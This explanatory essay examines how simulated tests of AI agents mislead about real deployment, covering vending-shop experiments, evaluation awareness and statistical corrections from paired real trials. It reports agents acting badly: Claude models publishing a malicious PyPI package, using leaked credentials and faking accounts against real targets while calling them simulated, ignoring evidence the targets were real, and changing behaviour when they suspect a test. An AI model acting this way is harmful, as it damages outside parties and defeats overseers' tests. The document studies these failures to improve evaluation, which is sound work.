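Unlike tests with simulated customers, some tests of medical knowledge give the AI a complete description of a case and no patient to question. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) that shows how much the missing patient can matter.

The experiment gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some had help from one of three language models, and a control group did not. Working alone, the models did well. Yet *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that people who used them were no better than the control group at deciding what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that people and models did not exchange all the necessary information, and that people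 had trouble using the models' suggestions.

Medical training does not guarantee a better result. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with only conventional resources, although the model again did well on its own.

The test of the model alone left out two steps that people have to take, deciding which symptoms to mention and acting on the answer. An evaluator who made the written cases longer or harder would still learn nothing about either step. A simulated patient would restore the conversation, but if it volunteered every symptom at once, as the simulated customers tended to do with their details, the test would have the right steps but make the conversation too easy by disclosing too much. Bean and colleagues' experiment was also a kind of preview, since the participants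 were not ill and faced no consequences for choosing badly.

A test of hacking ability can leave out the defenders. Suppose an institute builds a copy of a company's network that includes every stage of an intrusion, but assigns nobody to defend it. An agent that completes the test has shown that it can carry out the stages in order, but not that it would succeed against a well-defended company, where somebody might notice the intrusion and cut off the agent's access. Changing how long each stage takes would not fix this, because a defender could close a route altogether.

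The institute could learn more from a failure in such a test. An agent that cannot finish a task when nobody resists it will probably also fail against resistance, unless the test held it back in some other way, such as with a short time limit. A test without obstacles is therefore better for ruling out a capability than for showing that an agent would succeed in deployment.

### A simulated shop and a real one

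The AI safety company Andon Labs has run businesses with AI agents both in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulated version, the vending-machine business mentioned earlier. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, but a formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o estimates a normal price, normal sales and how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusts each day's sales for factors such as the weather and the day of the week.

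Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, although it increased its net worth in only three of them. A person who tried the task once finished with $844.

Andon Labs and Anthropic then put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Customers used the office's messaging system to talk the agent into discount codes, price cuts and free goods. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube, others did too, and the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

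The loss alone does not show that the simulation was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to make money in two of its five simulated runs, so one real loss would be unsurprising even if the simulation were perfect. The model, goods and trial length also differed, so this is not a true paired trial. How the shop lost money is more informative.

| What happened in the real shop | What the simulation had instead | Fault in the simulation |
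|---|---|---|
| Customers argued for discounts | Customers who could not speak | Missing step |
| Customers asked for unusual goods | Customers who bought only what was in the machine | Missing step |
| Coke Zero cost $3 beside a fridge where it was free | An estimate of the normal price and sales | Wrong quantity |

Andon Labs could have corrected the demand for Coke Zero in its simulation by changing a number. But nobody in the simulation could plead with the agent, so changing numbers would not have revealed that it gives in when customers plead.

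The simulated runs were a better guide to other failures. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed its stock had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account. In the real shop, the agent said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, then sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff when people questioned this. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Still, readers of the simulated runs would have known that an agent left in charge for weeks might lose track of its situation and raise the alarm.

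The real shop was also a distorted preview of an ordinary business. Its customers worked at an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler, and the agent's emails never went to real suppliers. Later deployments had similar customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where people usually tried to fool each agent several times a day. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The simulated customers could not cheat, and the real ones probably cheated more than the public would, so an ordinary shop's results may fall between the two.

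Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that results improved in the second phase of its office shop, and weeks with a loss became rare. Newer models ran the business, the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and instructions made it check costs before quoting a price. It is hard to tell which change helped most, particularly since employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The agent was still easy to mislead. It and a second agent acting as its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. The designer of a simulated vending machine would probably not have included this situation.

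Designers can add events to a simulation once they know about them. According to Epoch AI, the second version of the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average balance of $11,182 in a competition between simulated vending machines.

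Andon Labs' real businesses in 2026 have looked much weaker, though none is a fair match for that result. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, a Stockholm café run by Google's Gemini took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. The agent handled permits and job advertisements well, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes forgot to order bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames its limited memory of earlier orders. Agents also forgot orders in the original simulation, although Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and a full memory. The simulation had again revealed a step that goes wrong in practice, but its scores were no guide to what a café would earn.

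Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. The original simulation estimated normal sales for every product, so an agent that stocked sensible goods at sensible prices could count on buyers. Even in the real store, some consequences were milder than they would be for an independent business. Fortune (2026) reports that the store's two workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay whatever the agent decides.

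Adding detail to the simulated shops would not remove every difference from the real ones, because an agent may also act differently if it realises its customers are not real. In an example Andon Labs showed at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

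## What changes when the system can tell the test from real use?

Claude Fable 5's excuse for skipping the simulated payment shows the main limit of the comparison with navigators. In the four-junction building, the corridor from C to D is 60 metres long whether or not anyone has made a virtual copy of it, but an AI system's behaviour isn't fixed in this way. If the system acts differently because it thinks it is being tested, the preview changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to observe.

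People who treat a virtual building as a game partly resemble an AI system that can tell a test from real use. Some of the people in Savino and colleagues' virtual streets walked through objects, and a volunteer in the fire officer's virtual drill might stroll to the exit because there is no fire. But everyone in Ewart and Johnson's virtual building knew it was virtual, and an evaluator could at least assume that they all did. An AI system may recognise one test and not the next, and the evaluator often can't tell which ones it recognised.

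Evaluation awareness is an AI system's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Researchers use the term for at least three things: voicing that belief, telling tests from real use when asked, and behaving differently because of the belief. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that detecting a test and changing behaviour in response can be partly independent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure.

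A simple calculation shows how the three fit together. Suppose the refund agent breaks company policy in 10% of cases when it thinks the customer is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of sandbox cases and 50% of real ones, it will break policy in 1% of cases in the sandbox and 5% in deployment. In general, the deployment rate exceeds the sandbox rate by

(*t* − *d*) × (*u* − *w*),

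where *t* and *d* are the shares of cases in which the agent suspects a test, in the sandbox and in deployment, and *u* and *w* are its rates of misconduct when it is unsuspecting and when it is wary. The gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect what it does. (This assumes that the two settings are otherwise alike.)

### How often do models suspect a test?

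Researchers measure voiced suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) review earlier results of this kind in *EvalDetectBench*. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported the same year that voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had risen from 20% to 80% during training.

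An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in one. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model may go on to dismiss it. Still, at that rate, an evaluator who ran 100 cases would have only four in which the model didn't voice the suspicion.

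Even those four would not be a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention suspecting a test less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

Li and colleagues measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use by giving them records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the probability that a random test record would score higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

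A model that can tell tests from real use can still mistake real use for a test. In a side experiment, six models judged records of real coding sessions and called them tests in about half their answers. The wording of the question also matters. When asked about the motivation behind some benchmark tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always took them for practical work, but when asked where the same tasks came from, it usually identified them as tests. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would recognise unprompted, although a model that answered dishonestly could score too low.

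Researchers can also study this without asking the model anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, a classifier at the best layer scored above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the model's activity contains information about the difference, but not that the model uses it.

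### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A model that mistakes a real setting for an exercise may do damage. Anthropic reported four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, described the real internet as a simulation.

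Mythos 5's task was to steal a secret from a fictional company. To do this, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. At one point it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident again that the internet was simulated.

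Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real by showing each piece of evidence, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly identified only 1% as such during the incident. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the original model had been told that it was offline and the copies lacked that context. But the model's answers also shifted over time in a way that the evidence did not justify. When Anthropic replayed the incident and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but in only about 15% some 180 actions later.

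Anthropic first reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. If so, "this is a simulation" may have been partly an excuse for the attack rather than its cause, and evaluators should be careful about treating a model's stated belief as its real one. Such an excuse can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

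Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in a test that AISI ran in July 2026. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, while describing its targets as "personas". AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

### Does the belief change what a model does?

Anthropic restarted the models from points in the incidents where they had taken or were about to take harmful actions, changed what the models saw, and counted how often they continued.

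| Model | What Anthropic changed | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | 100% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
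| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction forbidding access | 0% |

("Carried on" means acting outside the sandbox for Mythos 5, not backing off within ten turns for the research model, and any action against the real target for Opus 4.7. The 0% for Mythos 5 covers only its original plan. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.)

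The first two rows support the reply that a model's awareness need not change its behaviour. The technical signs raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox just as often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found the same with AISI's incident. They added to the model's notes up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

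The Opus 4.7 case suggests another reason why recognition may not matter. The model had already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, so further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. Evidence that the attack was forbidden did change it.

Belief may still matter. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan when a single line left no doubt that the host was real, and the research model always stopped when that conclusion was written into the start of its reasoning. The second result is limited, because it shows what the model does once convinced, not how easily evidence would convince it. The reruns also started after the models had done a lot of work on the task. A model that believed from the start that its targets were real might never have planned the attack.

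### Better behaviour or worse?

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it would in real use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. If models do more harm when they think nobody can get hurt, a test they recognise as simulated will overstate the harm they would do in deployment.

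Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect. Models generally did not attack when they suspected an alignment test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reruns of AISI's incident, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected such a test more often. Similarly, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which removing a model's reasoning about being in a test could increase its covert actions. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test will understate the harm in real use.

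A model that suspects nothing is real has an excuse for doing harm, while one that suspects someone is checking its behaviour has a reason to avoid doing harm. In the calculation for the refund agent, *u* − *w* is negative for the first suspicion and positive for the second. An evaluator who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated, because some models say this in deployment too. That seems right, since a model that will harm simulated people may one day mistake real people for simulated ones. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model has recognised the test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns because it suspected a simulation too often for them to be confident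 in the results.

### Do wrong quantities give a test away?

A sandbox's wrong quantities distort the results, and if they make the agent suspicious, they also change its behaviour. Models sometimes cite quantities as clues that an environment is not real. The research model in Anthropic's incidents noticed that a reply had arrived in 0.155 seconds and decided this was far too fast for a real connection. The connection was real, so a model might find a sandbox's delays suspicious even if they were accurate.

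Other clues don't involve quantities. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer in AISI's incident was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Anthropic suspects that a system can also recognise Anthropic's simulations from messages written by a language model.

The clues that a model mentions may not be the ones that made it suspicious, and none of these experiments changed one quantity at a time to find out. A direct test would give the refund agent the same cases with either instant replies or realistic delays, or with either tidy or messy customer records, then compare how often it suspected a test and what it did in each version.

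Implausible stakes are harder to fix than an unrealistic environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Developers can make the environment more realistic, but many of the dangers AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems. A model with this information could reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the files and delays are.

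A short test can mislead an evaluator even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then let it continue. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last item in its history, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A short test in which every instruction is recent would therefore overstate how well the model follows instructions over a long task. This error comes from having too few steps in the test, so a longer test would reduce it.

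Anthropic also suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. If so, models might suspect a test even when evaluators build it from records of real use, but they would be suspicious in deployment too. Such a test could still predict their behaviour well, because suspicion misleads evaluators only when it differs between the test and deployment.

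## How can a few real trials correct a distorted preview?

People who misjudge distances in a virtual environment can improve within minutes if they find out how far off they were. In a typical experiment, people walk blind to virtual targets, then practise with the display on, so that they see when they reach the target, and then repeat the blind walks. *More than just perception–action recalibration* (Kelly, Donaldson and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments by Richardson and Waller (2005 and 2007), Mohler, Creem-Regehr and Thompson (2006) and others in which brief practice lengthened people's estimates by up to 70%. *Walking through a virtual environment improves perceived size* (Siegel and Kelly, 2016) describes an experiment by Waller and Richardson (2008) in which estimates rose from around half the true distance to nearly all of it.

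The practice in the 2013 experiment took 18 walks and about three minutes, but people may need less. In *Recalibration of Perceived Distance in Virtual Environments Occurs Rapidly and Transfers Asymmetrically*, Kelly, Hammel and colleagues (2014) found that five walks produced a large improvement and that further walks added less.

People do seem to need to walk, however. Watching a simulated walk while standing still had no effect in Waller and Richardson's experiment, and reaching for virtual objects had no effect in the 2013 experiment. Seeing the scene during the walk is less important, since people in some of the early experiments also improved when they walked without seeing it and learned only afterwards how accurate they had been.

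### How far does the correction reach?

Someone who keeps stopping short could learn to walk further than seems right without seeing the distance any differently. To test for this, Siegel and Kelly let people hold a real football, then asked them to adjust a virtual one until it looked the same size. An object that seems too close also seems too small, so people who underestimate its distance should make the ball too big. Few people know this, so deliberately correcting how far they walk shouldn't change the size they choose.

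Siegel and Kelly ran the experiment twice, analysing results from 26 people and then 49. Each person practised with 15 walks of one to five metres.

| Judgement | First run, before and after practice | Second run, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Blind walking, 1–5 m | 63%, then 76% | 71%, then 80% |
| Ball size, 1–5 m | 57%, then 63% | 70%, then 73% |
| Ball size, 7–11 m | 61%, then 69% | 77%, then 84% |

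(The figures are judged distance as a share of true distance. Siegel and Kelly calculated it from the size of the ball in the last two rows.)

Practice removed only about a third of the shortfall in blind walking, far less than in Waller and Richardson's experiment. It changed people's judgements of the ball's size less than it changed their walking, which suggests that they partly saw the space differently and partly adjusted their walking. No group repeated the tests without practising, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tests.

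The correction extended to balls 7 to 11 metres away, although nobody had practised beyond five metres. In the 2014 experiments, however, practice with targets one or two metres away improved judgements at those distances but not at four or five metres, while practice with the farther targets improved judgements at both ranges. Siegel and Kelly suggest that short walks reveal too little error. Someone who sees every distance as 20% shorter than it is would be off by 20 centimetres at one metre and by a metre at five.

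Siegel, Kelly and Cherep (2017), in *Rescaling of perceived space transfers across virtual environments*, found that the improvement carried over to a second virtual environment. It is less clear whether virtual practice also distorts people's judgements of real distances. Ries, Interrante and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effect of a Virtual Avatar's Geometric and Motion Fidelity*, report that people in Waller and Richardson's experiment overestimated real distances after practising. *Measuring egocentric distance perception in virtual reality* cites an experiment in which estimates of real distances were almost exactly right before virtual walking and about 10% longer afterwards. Other research found no after-effect. A 10% error would be much smaller than the one that practice corrects in the headset, but it would make a real 60-metre corridor seem 66 metres long.

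The picture can also move at the wrong speed as people walk. In Savage and colleagues' study, for example, each step moved the view as far as three steps would. Creem-Regehr and colleagues review several experiments in which such a mismatch changed how far people later walked without seeing in the real world, so wrong feedback can create an error that persists after people leave the virtual environment.

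Practice in the virtual copy of the four-junction building would correct how a visitor sees the copy, but the copy's corridor from C to D would still be too short. Somebody has to measure the real corridor to correct that error.

### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

More runs in a distorted sandbox would not remove its bias, so an evaluator also needs measurements from the real setting. The evaluator can measure the bias with paired trials, in which the agent handles the same cases in both settings.

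The simplest correction takes the average of many simulated runs and adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials:

estimate = *S* + (*Y* − *X*)

*S* is the average over all the simulated runs, *Y* is the average real result in the *n* paired trials, and *X* is the average simulated result for the same cases. If the sandbox makes the agent look 16 points too good on average, *S* and *X* are both 16 points too high and the error cancels. The evaluator doesn't have to know what caused the error, because the difference between the real and simulated results includes the effects of slow payment systems, impatient customers and an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test.

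What remains is chance error. With very many simulated runs, nearly all of it comes from the paired differences, whose average has the variance

(*σ*² + *τ*² − 2*rστ*) / *n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the real results, *τ* is that of the simulated results, and *r* is the correlation between them, case by case. If the two standard deviations are equal, this becomes 2(1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n*. The average of the *n* real trials alone has variance *σ*²/*n*, so the simulation makes the estimate more precise only if *r* is above 0.5. Below that, the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulation and use the real trials.

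A more flexible version lets the evaluator decide how much weight to give the simulation:

estimate = *Y* + *w*(*S* − *X*)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the first formula, and setting *w* = 0 ignores the simulation. If the paired cases went better in the sandbox than cases usually do, they were probably easier than average, so the evaluator should lower the real result a little. The best weight is *rσ*/*τ*, which reduces the variance to (1 − *r*²)*σ*²/*n*.

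| Correlation between paired results | Worth of 100 paired trials, full weight | Worth of 100 paired trials, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

(Worth is the number of real trials that would give the same precision without a simulation, assuming equal standard deviations and very many simulated runs.)

With the best weight, a poor simulation does no harm, but the gain is small unless the correlation is high. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the paired trials. With only a dozen trials, a chance correlation could lead the evaluator to trust a useless simulation.

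The gain can be modest. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the refund agent succeeds in 90.5% of 10,000 sandbox runs of a 20-step task. The evaluator then draws 100 real requests at random, lets the agent handle them, and runs a copy of each in the sandbox. The agent succeeds in both settings in 73 cases, only in the sandbox in 18, and only in reality in 1, and it fails in both in 8.

That makes 91 successes in the sandbox and 74 in reality, so the corrected estimate is 90.5 − 17 = 73.5%. The 95% margin is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the 100 real trials alone. The 10,000 sandbox runs were therefore worth only about 19 extra real trials, or 26 with the best weight. (The correlation here is 0.45. The simulation still helps at full weight because its results vary less than the real ones, which lowers the correlation needed from 0.5 to 0.33.)

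The evaluator has to draw the paired cases from the same mix of tasks as the other cases. Suppose the company allowed real trials only on two-step tasks, where the success rates in the earlier example were 99% in the preview and 97% in deployment. The evaluator would then subtract two points from the forecast for every task, and the forecast for 20-step tasks would still be almost 15 points too high. People who practised only with near targets had similar trouble with far ones.

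### A robot arm and 120 objects

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction on a real robot arm. Its method, SureSim, gives the simulation full weight and calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, whereas the usual intervals rely on a fairly large sample.

The researchers gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a virtual model of each from a single photograph. For additional simulated runs, they used a library of more than 2,100 other virtual objects. They tested two control programs. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose program that they had trained further on seven objects. Scores included partial credit, for example for grasping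 the object but failing to let go of it.

| Test, with 60 paired trials | Correlation | Real score | Simulated score, same cases | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.70 | 24.6% | 18.8% | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 82.5% | 82.0% | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 98.3% | 93.2% | None |

With 700 additional simulated objects, SureSim's 90% interval for the tomato program was 16 points wide on average, compared with 18.7 for the real trials alone, a useful but modest reduction. Based on the variances Badithela and colleagues report, 60 paired trials could have been as informative as about 116 real ones. The actual gain was smaller, probably because an interval that is valid for any number of trials has to be wider.

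In the last test, the simulated runs added no precision. The simulator's average was only about five points too low, so an evaluator comparing averages would have thought it fairly accurate. But π0 succeeded almost every time, and the simulator did not predict the few failures. The paired differences had about twice the variance of the real results (0.029 against 0.014), so more simulated runs could not help.

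The two π0 tests differed only in that the second left out the hardest starting position. Most of the correlation in the first test must therefore have come from how well the simulator distinguished that position from the easier ones. An evaluator can't assume that a correlation found for a simulator with one program and one mix of cases will hold for other programs or mixes.

To raise the correlation for the tomato program, Badithela and colleagues compared each object's average over five real attempts with its average over 100 simulated ones, because single attempts depend too much on luck. Someone testing the refund agent could likewise run the sandbox copy of each real case 20 times and average the results. This takes little effort and requires no more real trials.

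They also tested control variates, an established method that estimates how much weight to give the simulation. To check the intervals against a known answer, they used one simulator in place of reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. Results from the two had a correlation of 0.97, so almost any method should have done well. Control variates gave narrower intervals than the "real" trials alone at 90% confidence, but not at stricter levels. The intervals also seemed to miss the true average more often as they added simulated runs. Estimating the weight is still a good idea, but an evaluator with few paired trials should not assume the resulting margin of error is accurate.

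SureSim's guarantee requires the paired cases and the additional simulated cases to come from the same population, a condition the robot experiment did not quite meet. In the test with four positions, π0 scored 82.0% in simulation on the objects that had real counterparts but 77.2% on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 78%, although the real robot scored 82.5%. If the evaluator wants to know how π0 handles toy kitchen items like the 120 with real counterparts, the correction makes the estimate worse. For a wider range of objects, 78% may be the better figure, but only if the simulator is equally accurate for objects that nobody tried on the real robot.

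### Tests built from records of real use

Paired trials expose real customers to the agent's mistakes. A test built from records of real use avoids this. OpenAI has built evaluations this way from its models' production traffic.

For the refund agent, an evaluator could draw a random sample of last month's requests, restore the order, payment record and conversation for each as they stood at some point, and let a new agent take the next step. A grader would then count how often the agent breaks company policy. The sample contains the real mix of ordinary and disputed refunds, and real customers' short, incomplete messages, which simulated customers imitated badly. It may also look less like a test to the agent, although models can mistake real use for a test.

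However, the record is useful only until the new agent does something different from the old one. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for a photograph of the damaged goods, nobody knows how that customer would have replied. The evaluator can stop there and grade a single step, which misses anything that would have gone wrong later, or let a simulated customer take over, which introduces the distortions of simulation.

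The evaluator can check how well such a test predicts by recording the expected rate of each kind of misconduct before release, then applying the same grader to a random sample of conversations afterwards. The forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming the new agent will behave like the old one. Otherwise, it may look accurate only because little has changed.

Privacy limits who can run these tests, because an outside evaluator may have no right to see the names, addresses and payment details in the records. Removing those details can change the task, since a refund agent may have to check that the name on the order matches the customer's. The company may also have to leave out customers who refuse to let it use their conversations, and they may differ from those who agree.

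Records also reflect what the old system could do. If the old agent could only answer questions, few customers will have asked it to move money between accounts, so the records will contain little about how a new agent would use that power. People's requests will probably change once they learn what the new agent can do.

Rare events are easy to miss even with plenty of data. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 10,000 records has about a 90% chance of showing no harmful cases. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in 10,000, or 300 in a million. Evaluators can also search the records for risky requests and test those more heavily, but this helps only with risks that somebody has thought of.

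Some harms are too serious to test in real trials. An evaluator can't give an agent control of a real hospital's equipment to see whether the agent would sabotage it, and hopes that no records of such sabotage exist. Without real results to compare with those from the sandbox, neither kind of correction is possible for these harms.

### What should a test report state?

Readers of a test result need enough information to tell whether anyone has corrected it. Li and colleagues' survey of programs for robots and other physical systems lists five things that reports rarely state: the cost of the evaluation, how much results vary, whether the system could inspect the judge that scored it, how often that judge was wrong, and how simulated results relate to real ones.

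Reports on AI agents have similar gaps. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share may differ across the field. Caban proposes minimum values for one such measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system is deployed.

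Caban recommends comparing success rates with simulated and real users by a form of intraclass correlation, with a minimum of 0.70. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the simulation is wrong by the same amount every time, so it tests the level as well as the ranking. But a fixed minimum can mislead, because any correlation also depends on how much the cases differ. π0's simulated results with three starting positions would have failed this standard even though their average was only five points off. An evaluator who needs a success rate should also report the average paired difference and its margin.

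For the refund agent, a short report might look like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantities matched to real records | Mix of ordinary and disputed refunds, size of orders |
| Quantities not matched | Failure rate of each step, customers' patience |
| Simulated runs | 10,000, with 90.5% successful |
| Paired trials | 100, drawn at random from one week's requests |
| Paired results | 91 successes in the sandbox, 74 in reality |
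| Corrected success rate | 73.5%, with a 95% interval from 65.6% to 81.4% |
| Verdict, if the company requires 80% | None |

On the sandbox result alone, which had a margin of error of only 0.6 points, the agent would have passed easily. The corrected estimate of 73.5% is below the required 80%, but its interval includes 80%, so the evaluator should withhold a verdict or run more paired trials. If the estimate stayed at 73.5%, about 150 paired trials in total would be enough to show that the agent falls short.

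An evaluator should also decline to give a verdict when the measuring instrument is unreliable. Zhan and colleagues accepted a camera's evidence about smart lights only after confirming that the camera could tell on from off. Otherwise, they recorded "no verdict" and counted those cases, because an evaluator who drops awkward trials without reporting them can make a simulator appear to agree with reality almost perfectly.

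A correction also stops being valid if the company replaces the agent's underlying model, because the paired trials were run on the old agent, and the new one may fail in other places or recognise the sandbox more often. The evaluator then needs new paired trials before making a forecast. When those are impossible, as with sabotage in a hospital, the evaluator can still report what the agent did in the sandbox, but should not infer a deployment rate from it.
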